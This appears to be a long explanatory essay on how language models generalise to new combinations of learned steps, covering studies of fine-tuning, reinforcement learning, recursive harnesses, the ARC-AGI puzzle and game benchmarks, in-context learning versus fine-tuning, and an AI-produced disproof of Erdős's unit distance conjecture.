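Results from a network trained on two operations may not apply to one trained on thousands. Two operations form only four pairs, so the training data contain hardly any evidence that any operation can follow any other. Similarly, Li and Webb's networks failed to use words in new roles after training on 100 words, but succeeded after training on many more.

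Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and Qwen3 with 14 billion, on the letter problems. On new pairs, Llama 3 scored 8.52% and Qwen3 scored 0.01%. When the fine-tuning problems all had two steps, both models got 100% on two-step problems and 0% on one-step problems. The models seem to have learned a fixed template for a two-step answer. If they were just unreliable, they would have done better on one-step problems, which leave less room for mistakes.

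But this came from fine-tuning on a very narrow set of problems in an invented notation, which the models had answered at random beforehand. The experiments are strong evidence that a model trained on a narrow set of problems learns habits that work only on similar ones. They are weaker evidence about what a model can do with operations that appeared in many settings during its training.

### When knowing the steps is enough

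Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, work out when a model that has learned the steps can safely chain them. They consider a model trained on single steps but never on the complete chain, and prove that

loss on the new chain ≤ (Bk / ln 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

Here T is the number of steps, k is the number of tokens the model writes at each step, and B is the largest possible loss. R₁ to R_T are the model's average losses on steps 1 to T.

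The proof is based on the first mistake. If the model gives a wrong token the highest probability, the right token's probability is at most 1/2. The loss on that token is then at least ln 2, about 0.69, and the average over the step's k tokens is at least ln 2 / k. So if a step's average loss is very small, mistakes in it must be rare. The chance of any mistake is at most the sum of the chances at each step, whether or not the mistakes are independent.

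If each of ten steps goes wrong 0.1% of the time, the chain goes wrong at most 1% of the time. The formula gives a looser limit. With 20 tokens per step and a maximum loss of 4.6, it multiplies the total loss across steps by about 133, so ten steps with an average loss of 0.0001 each give a limit of 0.13. Still, this limit can be small for a chain that never occurred in training, whereas the total variation bound is uninformative for any test made up entirely of new combinations.

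The theorem assumes that the steps in training come from the same distribution as the steps in the new chain's correct solution. If they do not, the bound gains an extra term for the difference at every step. The theorem also assumes that the text in front of the model contains everything needed for the next step. Training must also show the model correct intermediate steps, so the theory does not cover RL.

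The need for matching distributions explains how this theorem and the results of Zhao and colleagues can both be right. When one shift follows another, each is familiar on its own, but the network's input at the second step also includes the first instruction. No training example had contained two shifts, so the second step was new to the network.

In their own experiment, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion weights, on strings made from six symbols. The model had to learn five operations: reversing, substituting, duplicating, removing duplicates and rotating. In its chain of thought, it wrote down the current string and the remaining operations. The table gives its accuracy on new problems.

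| Training problems | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three and five steps | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Three steps, without chain of thought | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

The model trained on three-step problems generalised to nine-step problems, solving 79.3% of them, but compounding error alone would predict 98%. Its 99.3% accuracy on three-step problems implies about 99.8% per step, compared with about 97.5% per step on the nine-step problems. Each step was harder in the longer problems, perhaps because the lists of operations were longer or because repeated duplication can produce longer strings.

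Other runs resembled the "jump" test in SCAN. One operation appeared in training only by itself, while the other four also appeared in chains. The model got between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems right, depending on which operation was left out of the chains. Some test problems may not have contained that operation, but if all five were equally common, about 87% of nine-step problems would have. A model that couldn't combine it with the others would then have scored at most about 13%. So the model must have combined it successfully in most cases, which Lake and Baroni's transformer could not do with "jump" after training from scratch.

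Restating the current string and the remaining operations at the start of each written step helped most on long problems. Without the restatement, average accuracy in these runs fell from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step problems and from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step problems.

### Where pattern matching has to stop

Critics often say that language models only match patterns, without defining the phrase. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) define it exactly in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, which makes it possible to predict which new cases pattern matching can handle.

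Suppose that Alice's mother and Bob's boss are the same woman, but this fact isn't in the training data. The data do give the same birthplace and profession for both. A learner could infer that "Alice's mother" and "Bob's boss" are interchangeable. If the data also show that Bob's boss plays the cello, the learner could then answer a question it has never seen, such as "Which instrument does Alice's mother play?"

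Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalisation by substitutions of this kind. The coverage of a training set is all the questions that can be reached from a training example through such substitutions. The learner treats two descriptions as interchangeable only if they share at least k questions. Coverage depends only on the data, so researchers can compute it before training. A learner that relies only on substitution has no basis for answering questions outside the coverage.

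To test this, Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch on two-step problems with 50 symbols. They took the facts from random tables so that no other regularity could help. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at about 2%, which is chance for 50 possible answers, however long training went on. Within the coverage, the networks learned a case sooner when more shared questions supported the substitution. With 5,000 training examples, each test case whose separate steps were familiar already had at least one shared question supporting it, but the networks needed about 20,000 examples to get nearly all of these cases right.

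The amount of data needed also rises steeply with the number of symbols. For two-step problems, Chang and colleagues prove that it grows roughly as the number of symbols to the power 2.5 − 0.5/k. The measured power was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols requires about 4.8 times as many examples. For three-step problems, the measured power was 2.58, so doubling requires about 6 times as many. The powers were similar for networks with between 68 million and 1.5 billion weights, so greater size did not slow this growth. Training the networks to write the intermediate answers did slow it, and doubling the number of symbols in three-step problems then required only about 3.4 times as many examples.

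Substitution fails on some problems even with plenty of data. Suppose the weather affects both which road a driver takes and how long the journey on that road lasts. Two mornings on which the driver takes the same road are not interchangeable, because the weather may still differ and change the length of the journey. On such problems, networks failed to reach full accuracy after ordinary training on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations. One network reached 96% after much longer training, but it represented the intermediate result separately for each value of the variable that affected both steps. A chain of thought helped but did not remove the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may be partly why language models struggle with planning, where the same fact often matters at several stages.

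These limits apply only to learners that rely on substitution. Chang and colleagues say a learner can also generalise by using a general property of an operation, such as the order of its inputs not mattering, or by recognising that the same operation occurs at different steps. Neither could help with the random tables. In the string problems of Liang and colleagues, reversing a string is the same operation at step two and step nine, which may be why the model could go so far beyond its training. Ordinary problems have plenty of regularities like this, so the limit found with random tables is not a general limit on language models.

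### Whether reinforcement learning teaches new combinations

The networks discussed so far learned by imitating correct solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts, so it might come across combinations that nobody has shown it.

In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) found no sign of this in small networks with 45 million weights. They used a shift and a letter substitution much like those of Zhao and colleagues. The pretraining data included each operation applied twice, but no mixed pairs, in which one operation follows the other. The networks scored 0% on mixed pairs, and still scored 0% after RL, even when the RL training included mixed pairs. When mixed pairs made up only 2.5% of the pretraining data, the networks scored 75% before any RL, and RL then raised the score by at most 10 percentage points.

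Like Fu and Liu, they scored each attempt against others at the same problem, so when every attempt was wrong, training had nothing to reinforce. Ni and colleagues also prove a more general result. Let Q be the probability that the pretrained model answers a problem correctly. If RL reaches its theoretical optimum, the new probability is

aQ / (1 − Q + aQ)

where a depends on how strongly training penalises departures from the pretrained model. In other words, RL multiplies the odds of a right answer by a. If a is 100, a probability of 50% becomes 99%, and 1% becomes about 50%. One in a million becomes only one in 10,000, and zero stays zero.

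A language model almost never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit is whether the model ever produces a right answer during training. With 1,000 problems, eight attempts at each and a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt, the expected number of successes is 0.008. But a model that scores 0% on a test can still have a large enough chance of success for training to work. In another of the experiments, networks pretrained on two-step and three-step problems scored 0% on one-step problems, but RL on one-step problems raised their score by 6 points.

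The theorem also treats each problem separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them. Practice on problems that a model sometimes solves could therefore raise its chances of solving others that RL never rewarded. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, reported such an effect with invented string functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), by He, Li and colleagues, describes the result as RL teaching a model to nest functions inside one another.

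*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) looked more closely at the new combinations, using the number puzzle Countdown. The player has to reach a target using each given number once. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The researchers used RL to train pretrained models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on puzzles with three or four numbers, then gave the models 32 attempts at each of a set of larger puzzles. The models solved between 68% and 75% of the five-number puzzles at least once, and between 41% and 45% of the six-number puzzles.

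Larger puzzles test length generalisation, so Park and colleagues ran a separate test of composition. They removed from training every puzzle based on the form A/B + C, along with its four-number extensions, such as A/(B + C) + D. The smallest model still learned to use these forms. Before RL, it could already write such expressions, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even when the researchers sampled 512 times as many attempts as in training. RL therefore taught the model when to use forms it could already produce, which is more than making a known answer more likely. This result does not contradict that of Ni and colleagues, because their networks had no experience of the combination.

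Accuracy also depended on how the steps were arranged. Among the smallest model's four-number solutions whose final operation was division, 88% were correct when two numbers stood on each side of the division sign, but only 61% when one stood on the left and three on the right. In the second arrangement, such as A/(B − C/D), the model has to write the division sign before the three-number expression it divides by. The gap was smaller in the largest model, at 91% and 80%.

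*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used school competition mathematics, linking pairs of problems so that the answer to one supplied a number in the other. For example, the first problem asks for X, the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The second has Y in place of one of its numbers, where Y is 6 less than X. The model must solve the first problem, getting 7, to find out that Y is 1. Linking problems also makes easy ones useful for training again. Late in ordinary RL, a model with 4 billion weights was getting about 75% of its training problems right on every attempt, and such problems provide no training signal, just like those it always gets wrong.

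After RL on linked pairs, models did much better on chains of three problems, which they had not practised. The smallest model scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary RL, and the largest, with 30 billion weights, scored 78%, compared with 58%. Part of the gain may come from solving each problem more reliably. If a model must solve all three problems and its chances of solving each are independent, an increase in accuracy on each problem from 74% to 89% would account for the smallest model's gain. The models also improved on ordinary mathematics tests, which suggests that they had become better at individual problems too.

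However, a comparison on standard tests shows that linking the problems mattered. With 12,000 training examples in each case, the smallest model averaged 30.3% after training on linked pairs and 28.1% after training on the original problems. It averaged only 24.8% after training on pairs that shared a prompt but weren't linked, and 28.0% after training on linked pairs with the first answer given. The model seems to have benefited from having to find an intermediate result and then use it.

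He and colleagues compared practice on single operations with practice on sequences more directly. Their tasks used common ways of storing data in a program, such as lists and search trees, and involved operations such as inserting and deleting items. RL on single operations improved the models at those operations but helped little with sequences. RL on sequences improved both, and much of the gain carried over to sequences longer than those in training. The difference was greatest for tasks that required combining the results of separate series of steps at the end. On these tasks, models trained on single operations got nearly every single operation right, but their accuracy on the complete tasks soon fell to almost zero as the tasks grew longer.

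Their explanation combines compounding error with the question of which situations the model has practised. They prove that

chance of failing the sequence ≤ C × error rate on single operations

where C measures how much more often a situation comes up in the sequences than in the training on single operations. It is at least as large as the number of steps, and it can be far larger. If a certain half-finished search tree appears in one sequence out of ten but in only one training example out of 100,000, C is at least 10,000. An error rate of 0.1% on single operations then guarantees nothing about sequences. In the other direction, a model that completes most sequences must also get most first steps right, as long as a mistake there ruins the result. This explains why practice on sequences improves the single operations too.

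The studies can be compared by what the models brought to RL and what it rewarded.

| Study | Before RL | Practice in RL | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Each operation only with itself | Same or mixed pairs | Stayed at 0% |
| Park and colleagues | All the forms, but rarely in the right puzzles | Puzzles without one family of forms | Learned the missing forms |
| Xu and colleagues | Broad pretraining | Linked pairs of problems | Large gains on chains of three |
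| He and colleagues | Broad pretraining | Single operations | Little gain on sequences |
| He and colleagues | Broad pretraining | Sequences | Gains on longer sequences |

RL seems to need an occasional success to build on, which broad pretraining usually supplies. RL also needs problems that reward combining steps, because practising steps separately does not prepare a model for the situations that arise in the middle of a chain. This account fits all five rows, but it remains a hypothesis because the studies differ in many other ways, including model size. An experiment that varied both the pretraining and the practice in one set of models would test it better.

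### Making every step familiar

If a model is reliable only on familiar steps, a program can arrange the work so that the model rarely has to perform an unfamiliar one. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab tested this with a harness, the software that decides what a model receives as input and what happens to its output. An ordinary harness keeps adding to one text, so a long task eventually produces an input unlike anything in the model's training. Their preferred design, the Recursive Language Model, keeps the long document outside the model's input. The model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of a language model and combines the answers.

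The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short versions of six tasks, with and without a recursive harness, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Without the harness, the model often did better on the short tasks during training but improved less on the long ones. With the harness, scores on the long tasks closely followed those on the short ones. In the most extreme case, the training documents had at most 64,000 tokens and the test documents had 2 to 4 million.

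Code was enough for tasks that a short program could solve. When the model had to judge the meaning of many separate passages, it also needed the fresh copies. These were about as accurate on passages from long documents as on passages from short ones. The strategy also carried over to new subjects. A model that had practised finding texts with a similar writing style got better at finding analogous mathematics problems.

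In this arrangement, the network only has to devise the plan and handle each piece, while ordinary code keeps track of the pieces and combines the results. Such code is a symbol system of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, so the gains come from the combined system and don't show that the network could handle the whole chain alone.

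## Learning an unfamiliar task from a few examples

Breaking a long task into familiar steps works only when someone already knows the steps. A child who has learned column addition applies a known rule when adding longer numbers than usual, but a guest who watches two rounds of an unfamiliar card game before joining in has to work out the rules first.

How unfamiliar a task is depends on the learner's history, so learning a new task is hard to separate from applying a practised skill. Lake and Baroni's transformer worked out an invented language from a few examples, but only after practising on 100,000 other invented languages. One could say that it learned a new language or that it applied a practised skill at decoding such languages. Similarly, a person who learns a new card game from a few examples has probably played other card games.

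### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than how well it performs any one task. A program may play a game better than any person after millions of practice rounds, but in Chollet's view this is weak evidence of intelligence, because enough practice can make up for slow learning. A person who plays reasonably well after an hour has learned far more from each round.

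The measure depends on which resource one counts, because a learner can use little of one and a lot of another. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run tests based on this idea, lists data, time, computing power and risk in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

### Puzzles made of coloured cells

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, uses grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change. The solver has to find the rule behind the change and draw the result for a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and solvers need only very basic knowledge, such as that objects hold together and shapes can be symmetrical. Here is a tiny puzzle in the same style, with R, G and B for red, green and blue cells and dots for black ones.

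```
Example 1      Example 2      Test

R . .          G . .          . B R
. . B          . . .          . . .
. . .          B . .          . G .

becomes        becomes        becomes?

. . .          . . .
. . .          G . .
R . B          B . .
```

Example 1 suggests that coloured cells move to the bottom row. Example 2 rules this out, because the green cell stops one row higher, on top of the blue one. A better rule is that coloured cells fall until something stops them. In the test grid, red then falls to the bottom of its column and blue comes to rest on green:

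```
. . .
. B .
. G R
```

Other rules also fit both examples. One such rule changes only grids with two coloured cells, so it would leave the test grid, which has three, unchanged. People choose the falling rule because they know how objects behave.

People find ARC-AGI-1 puzzles easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and a puzzle takes people about 30 seconds on average. Programs did badly for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best competition entries solved more than 50% with test-time training, a short round of training on the examples in each puzzle.

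Language models that answered directly also did poorly. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the breakthrough of late 2024 to reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. A chain of thought lets a model propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another if it fails. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes how the best systems of 2025 made this procedure explicit by repeatedly generating and testing candidate solutions.

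ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used rules that interact or apply in sequence. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, and at least two people solved each one. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that o3 scored 3%. By December, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

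### The right grid by another rule

A correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of numbers, with 0 for black. A model could solve the puzzle above with a rule about numbers: in each column, put the zeros first and keep the other numbers in order. On grids like these, this rule always gives the same answer as letting the objects fall. The answers would differ if a later puzzle added a fixed shelf halfway down. Someone who thinks of falling objects will expect them to land on the shelf, but the sorting rule moves the shelf as well.

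In 2025 Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and her colleagues asked people and models to state the rules behind their answers to simple puzzles of this kind. Some models matched people's accuracy when given the grids as text, but the best models' rules captured the intended idea much less often than people's did, and often relied on surface features. This evidence is indirect, because the rule a model or person states may not be the one they used. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports Mitchell's view that AI is an "alien intelligence" with non-human ways of thinking, which researchers should study with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals. As a warning, she cites a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' body language.

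High scores may also come from practice on similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC files use those numbers for the two colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The foundation concludes that ARC data were well represented in the model's training, and believes that leading models have trained on very large numbers of such puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, a private test puzzle may be new to the model but of a familiar kind. The rise from 3% to 95.8% therefore probably overstates how much better models have become at learning something unfamiliar.

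### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns. The player gets no instructions and has to experiment to find out what the keys do and how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic mechanism, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 harder ones private, whose mechanisms overlap little with those of the public games.

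The score measures how few actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and a model takes a, then

level score = (h / a)²

with a cap for models that are much faster than people. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15.

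A score under 1% on this scale shows that a model is far from human performance, but it doesn't show how many levels the model completed. To limit costs, the testers stop a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so the slowest success they allow scores 4% for that level. A model that finished the first two levels of every five-level game at that pace would score only 0.8% overall. One that finished only the first level of each game, but at the baseline pace, would score 6.7%.

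To measure human performance, the foundation recruited 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that some people solved each game, and an average tester would score less than 100%. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck.

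In March 2026 the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The table gives later figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and, for November's standard setup, from two posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

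| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results list gives Fable 5.2 97.7%, which is presumably an adapted score, since the model got 79% on the standard setup.

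### What the setup contributes

In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies and loses its private reasoning after each move. The adapted setup preserves that reasoning and uses the developer's own software to compress long histories. ARC Prize reports the two separately because the standard setup compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it.

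OpenAI had argued for the second kind of test in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% instead of 7.8% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves. The effect was larger for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 35.2% on the standard setup and 96.7% on the adapted one with its reasoning effort set to "none". Its weights were the same in both cases, so losing its earlier work was much of what had held it back. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human testers don't lose their train of thought after every move.

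Some harnesses supply much more than memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the record of past moves and use it to plan ahead. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* notes that Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on the test on its own, although the public games are easier than the private ones. The people who designed the method deserve part of the credit for the 99%. Such help also doesn't work on every game. In the foundation's early tests, another harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The 97.1% result shows that the model could read the grids well enough to win.

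On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By the measure the test's designers chose, it learned these games more efficiently than a typical successful person. ARC Prize had expected that even after models began to solve the games, they would need much more exploration than people, but this was wrong.

But the test counts only moves in the game and doesn't limit how long a model can compute between them. Astra's best run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. Astra used few moves but a lot of computation, so whether it was more efficient than people depends on which of the two matters more.

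### Practice on similar games

The best score on the standard setup rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months. Better reasoning and practice on similar games could both have contributed. The foundation credits Opus 5's lead in July to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games without using any from the test.

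A second benchmark somewhat supports this suspicion. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. That was level with two competitors, and the gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanisms, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of this genre, though his test can't identify what training data Anthropic used.

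The ARC results suggest that skill at one kind of unfamiliar task may not carry over to another. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1% and 5.8%. If ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to learn new rules, these models would probably do better at the ARC-AGI-3 games. But the games also require exploration and a long memory, so the gap doesn't prove that the models' puzzle skill came from practice.

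Practice can't have taught the models the answers, because the private games have mechanisms that the public ones lack. It could have taught them useful habits, such as trying each key once, noting what changed and testing a guess before relying on it. People learn habits like these from other games. Astra's notes suggest that it also worked out the rules of each game. In one, it recorded the lengths of several movable parts, which control changed each part, and the order in which to extend and retract them.

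Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, welcomed these notes as a vindication. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems on open-ended tasks. ARC Prize also says the result does not prove general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

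### Games from the shop

Early in 2026, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued that AI was still very far from a general ability to play games. They wrote that a language model facing a game it has not seen before meets "almost certain failure". Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes their case. Systems that beat champions have trained on one game for a very long time, and small changes to its design can ruin their play. One agent driven by curiosity might need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while an average person usually figures out even new mechanisms in under ten hours. People learn so fast partly because they know a lot about objects and goals before they start.

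The ARC-AGI-3 scores supported the argument when it appeared. By September the general claim was false, because GPT-6 Astra could win dozens of games it had never seen, usually in fewer moves than people. The figure of four million key presses is also for an agent that learns by trial and error, so it is weak evidence about a language model that can reason about what it sees.

Togelius's group proposed a much harder challenge. A system would have to win the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without training on any of them, in about the time a person needs. Many of these games run in real time, with detailed three-dimensional scenes and less definite goals than a grid puzzle.

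Astra's results on commercial games are only partial evidence that it can learn unfamiliar tasks. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that Astra completed the puzzle game Portal on its own in 24 hours. In a 141-hour Minecraft test, it also got further than any other AI system before an explosion destroyed its equipment and it spent hours growing potatoes. But the web is full of guides to both games, so Astra didn't have to learn them from scratch. Any test that uses popular games will have this problem unless it is run before players have written about them.

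### Two ways to take in new information

A model playing one of these games learns in context, but developers can also teach a model something new by fine-tuning it. The two methods can give very different results even when the model is given the same information.

The best-known difference is the reversal failure. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that models fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". For example, training on "The composer of *Night Ferry* is Mara Voss" makes "Mara Voss" more likely after "The composer of *Night Ferry* is", but it doesn't directly make "*Night Ferry*" more likely after "Mara Voss composed". The network may therefore store the fact in one direction only. If the sentence is in the prompt instead, the model can use either name to look up the other.

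Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, tested people and models on the same material. They made up rankings of five famous Americans by skill at chess and taught only the four pairs that were adjacent in each ranking. Learners judged statements such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein" true or false, and the two names in a pair always came in the same order. The test then covered every pair in both orders. Some questions reversed a statement from the learning stage, and others required combining several statements, such as inferring that the person ranked first is better than the person ranked third.

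The 72 people went through the eight statements 20 times. Han and McClelland left out the 18 who were below 80% accuracy at the end of this stage. They fine-tuned three language models, with 67 to 70 billion weights each, on the same statements, and also gave the models the statements in context. People took about 10 repetitions to pass 90% accuracy, fine-tuning took 35, and learning in context took no more than two.

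The fine-tuned models ended with perfect scores on the statements they had learned, slightly better than people, but scored at chance on reversed statements. Their accuracy over the whole test was 78.5% when the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley, the expected order, and 72.8% when it put Presley higher. People scored 90.4% and 85.8%. The models did better in context than after fine-tuning, but still worse than people, and their prior associations with Einstein and Presley still led to errors on some questions.

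Leaving out a quarter of the people makes human learning look more reliable than it was, since no model was left out. The exclusion doesn't explain the main result, because the fine-tuned models had learned the statements at least as well as the remaining people but differed in what they could do with those statements.

Of the 54 people in the analysis, 29 said they had largely kept the full ranking in mind while learning, although nobody had told them to. People who worked from a ranking were faster than the others and about 10 percentage points more accurate. One of the models, Llama 3.1, hadn't made such a summary of the facts for itself, but it could use one, answering almost perfectly when the researchers gave it the ranking as a single line of text.

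*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), by Andrew Lampinen, McClelland and colleagues, compared in-context learning with fine-tuning when both used the same information. In-context learning usually generalised more flexibly, though fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse facts that belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. The researchers partly remedied the weakness of fine-tuning by having a model draw inferences from the facts in context, then adding those inferences to the fine-tuning examples so that training covered the reversed statements too.

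Models that learn in context tend to copy the most similar example instead of finding the general rule. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tried to correct this by making a model write down a rule from three examples before it saw the question. In models that had not been trained to do this, accuracy on a set of unfamiliar tasks fell, from 53.3% to 38.3% for Qwen3-4B and from 73.7% to 61.7% for GPT-5. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-4B for rules that helped a second, unchanged copy of the model answer correctly, and accuracy rose to 63.0%. The rules also changed much less when the researchers removed one of the three examples, which suggests that they no longer depended on a single case.

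One of Han and McClelland's findings, that language models don't reorganise information without help, no longer holds for the best models of 2026 when they learn in context. The models they tested dated from 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models became common. In its notes on the ARC games, Astra reduces a long series of moves to a short list of objects and rules, using a notation nobody supplied.

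The results on fine-tuning may have held up better, because fine-tuning still usually works by making certain words more likely to follow others. A model is most likely to fail at reversals when its training text gives a fact in only one order, so it will seldom fail on well-known facts, which appear in both. The problem matters most for new or obscure information that a company wants to build into a model permanently. Putting the information in the prompt avoids the problem, but the company then has to supply it again in every new conversation.

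## New mathematics as a test of going beyond the training data

High scores on puzzles and games leave some doubt about whether the model had practised on similar ones. Open problems in mathematics remove part of that doubt, because a model cannot copy a proof that nobody has written. AI systems have solved many such problems since May 2026, including some of the most famous. The argument from these results to a claim about generalisation has five steps:

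1. Nobody had a proof before the model produced one.
2. The training data therefore contained no proof for the model to copy.
3. The model's proof is correct.
4. Luck or blind search would almost never produce a correct proof of a hard problem.
5. So the model applied what it had learned to a case that its training data did not cover.

Correctness is the easiest part to check, because mathematicians can read a proof, and programs such as Lean can check every step of one written in a formal language. It is harder to be sure that nobody had already proved the result. According to Quanta Magazine, a website that tracks problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. The training data could include a forgotten paper with such a solution. This is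 less likely for a famous problem, because specialists would probably have noticed a solution.

The conclusion depends on what "cover" means. A new proof usually combines known theorems and methods in a way nobody has tried, so producing one may require only compositional generalisation. A proof that also used a new method would require something more.

### Points in the plane

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², every point far enough from the edge of the grid has 16 others at distance √65, and shrinking the grid turns that distance into 1. Replacing 65 with 65 × 17 = 1,105 doubles the 16 to 32 but requires a larger grid. Erdős balanced these two effects to get about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and he conjectured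 that no arrangement could keep it above some fixed number greater than 1.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The proof shows that, for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart. In the simplified version ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n^(1+ε) exceeds 2n only when n has at least about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. This still disproves the conjecture, which was about what happens as n grows without limit.

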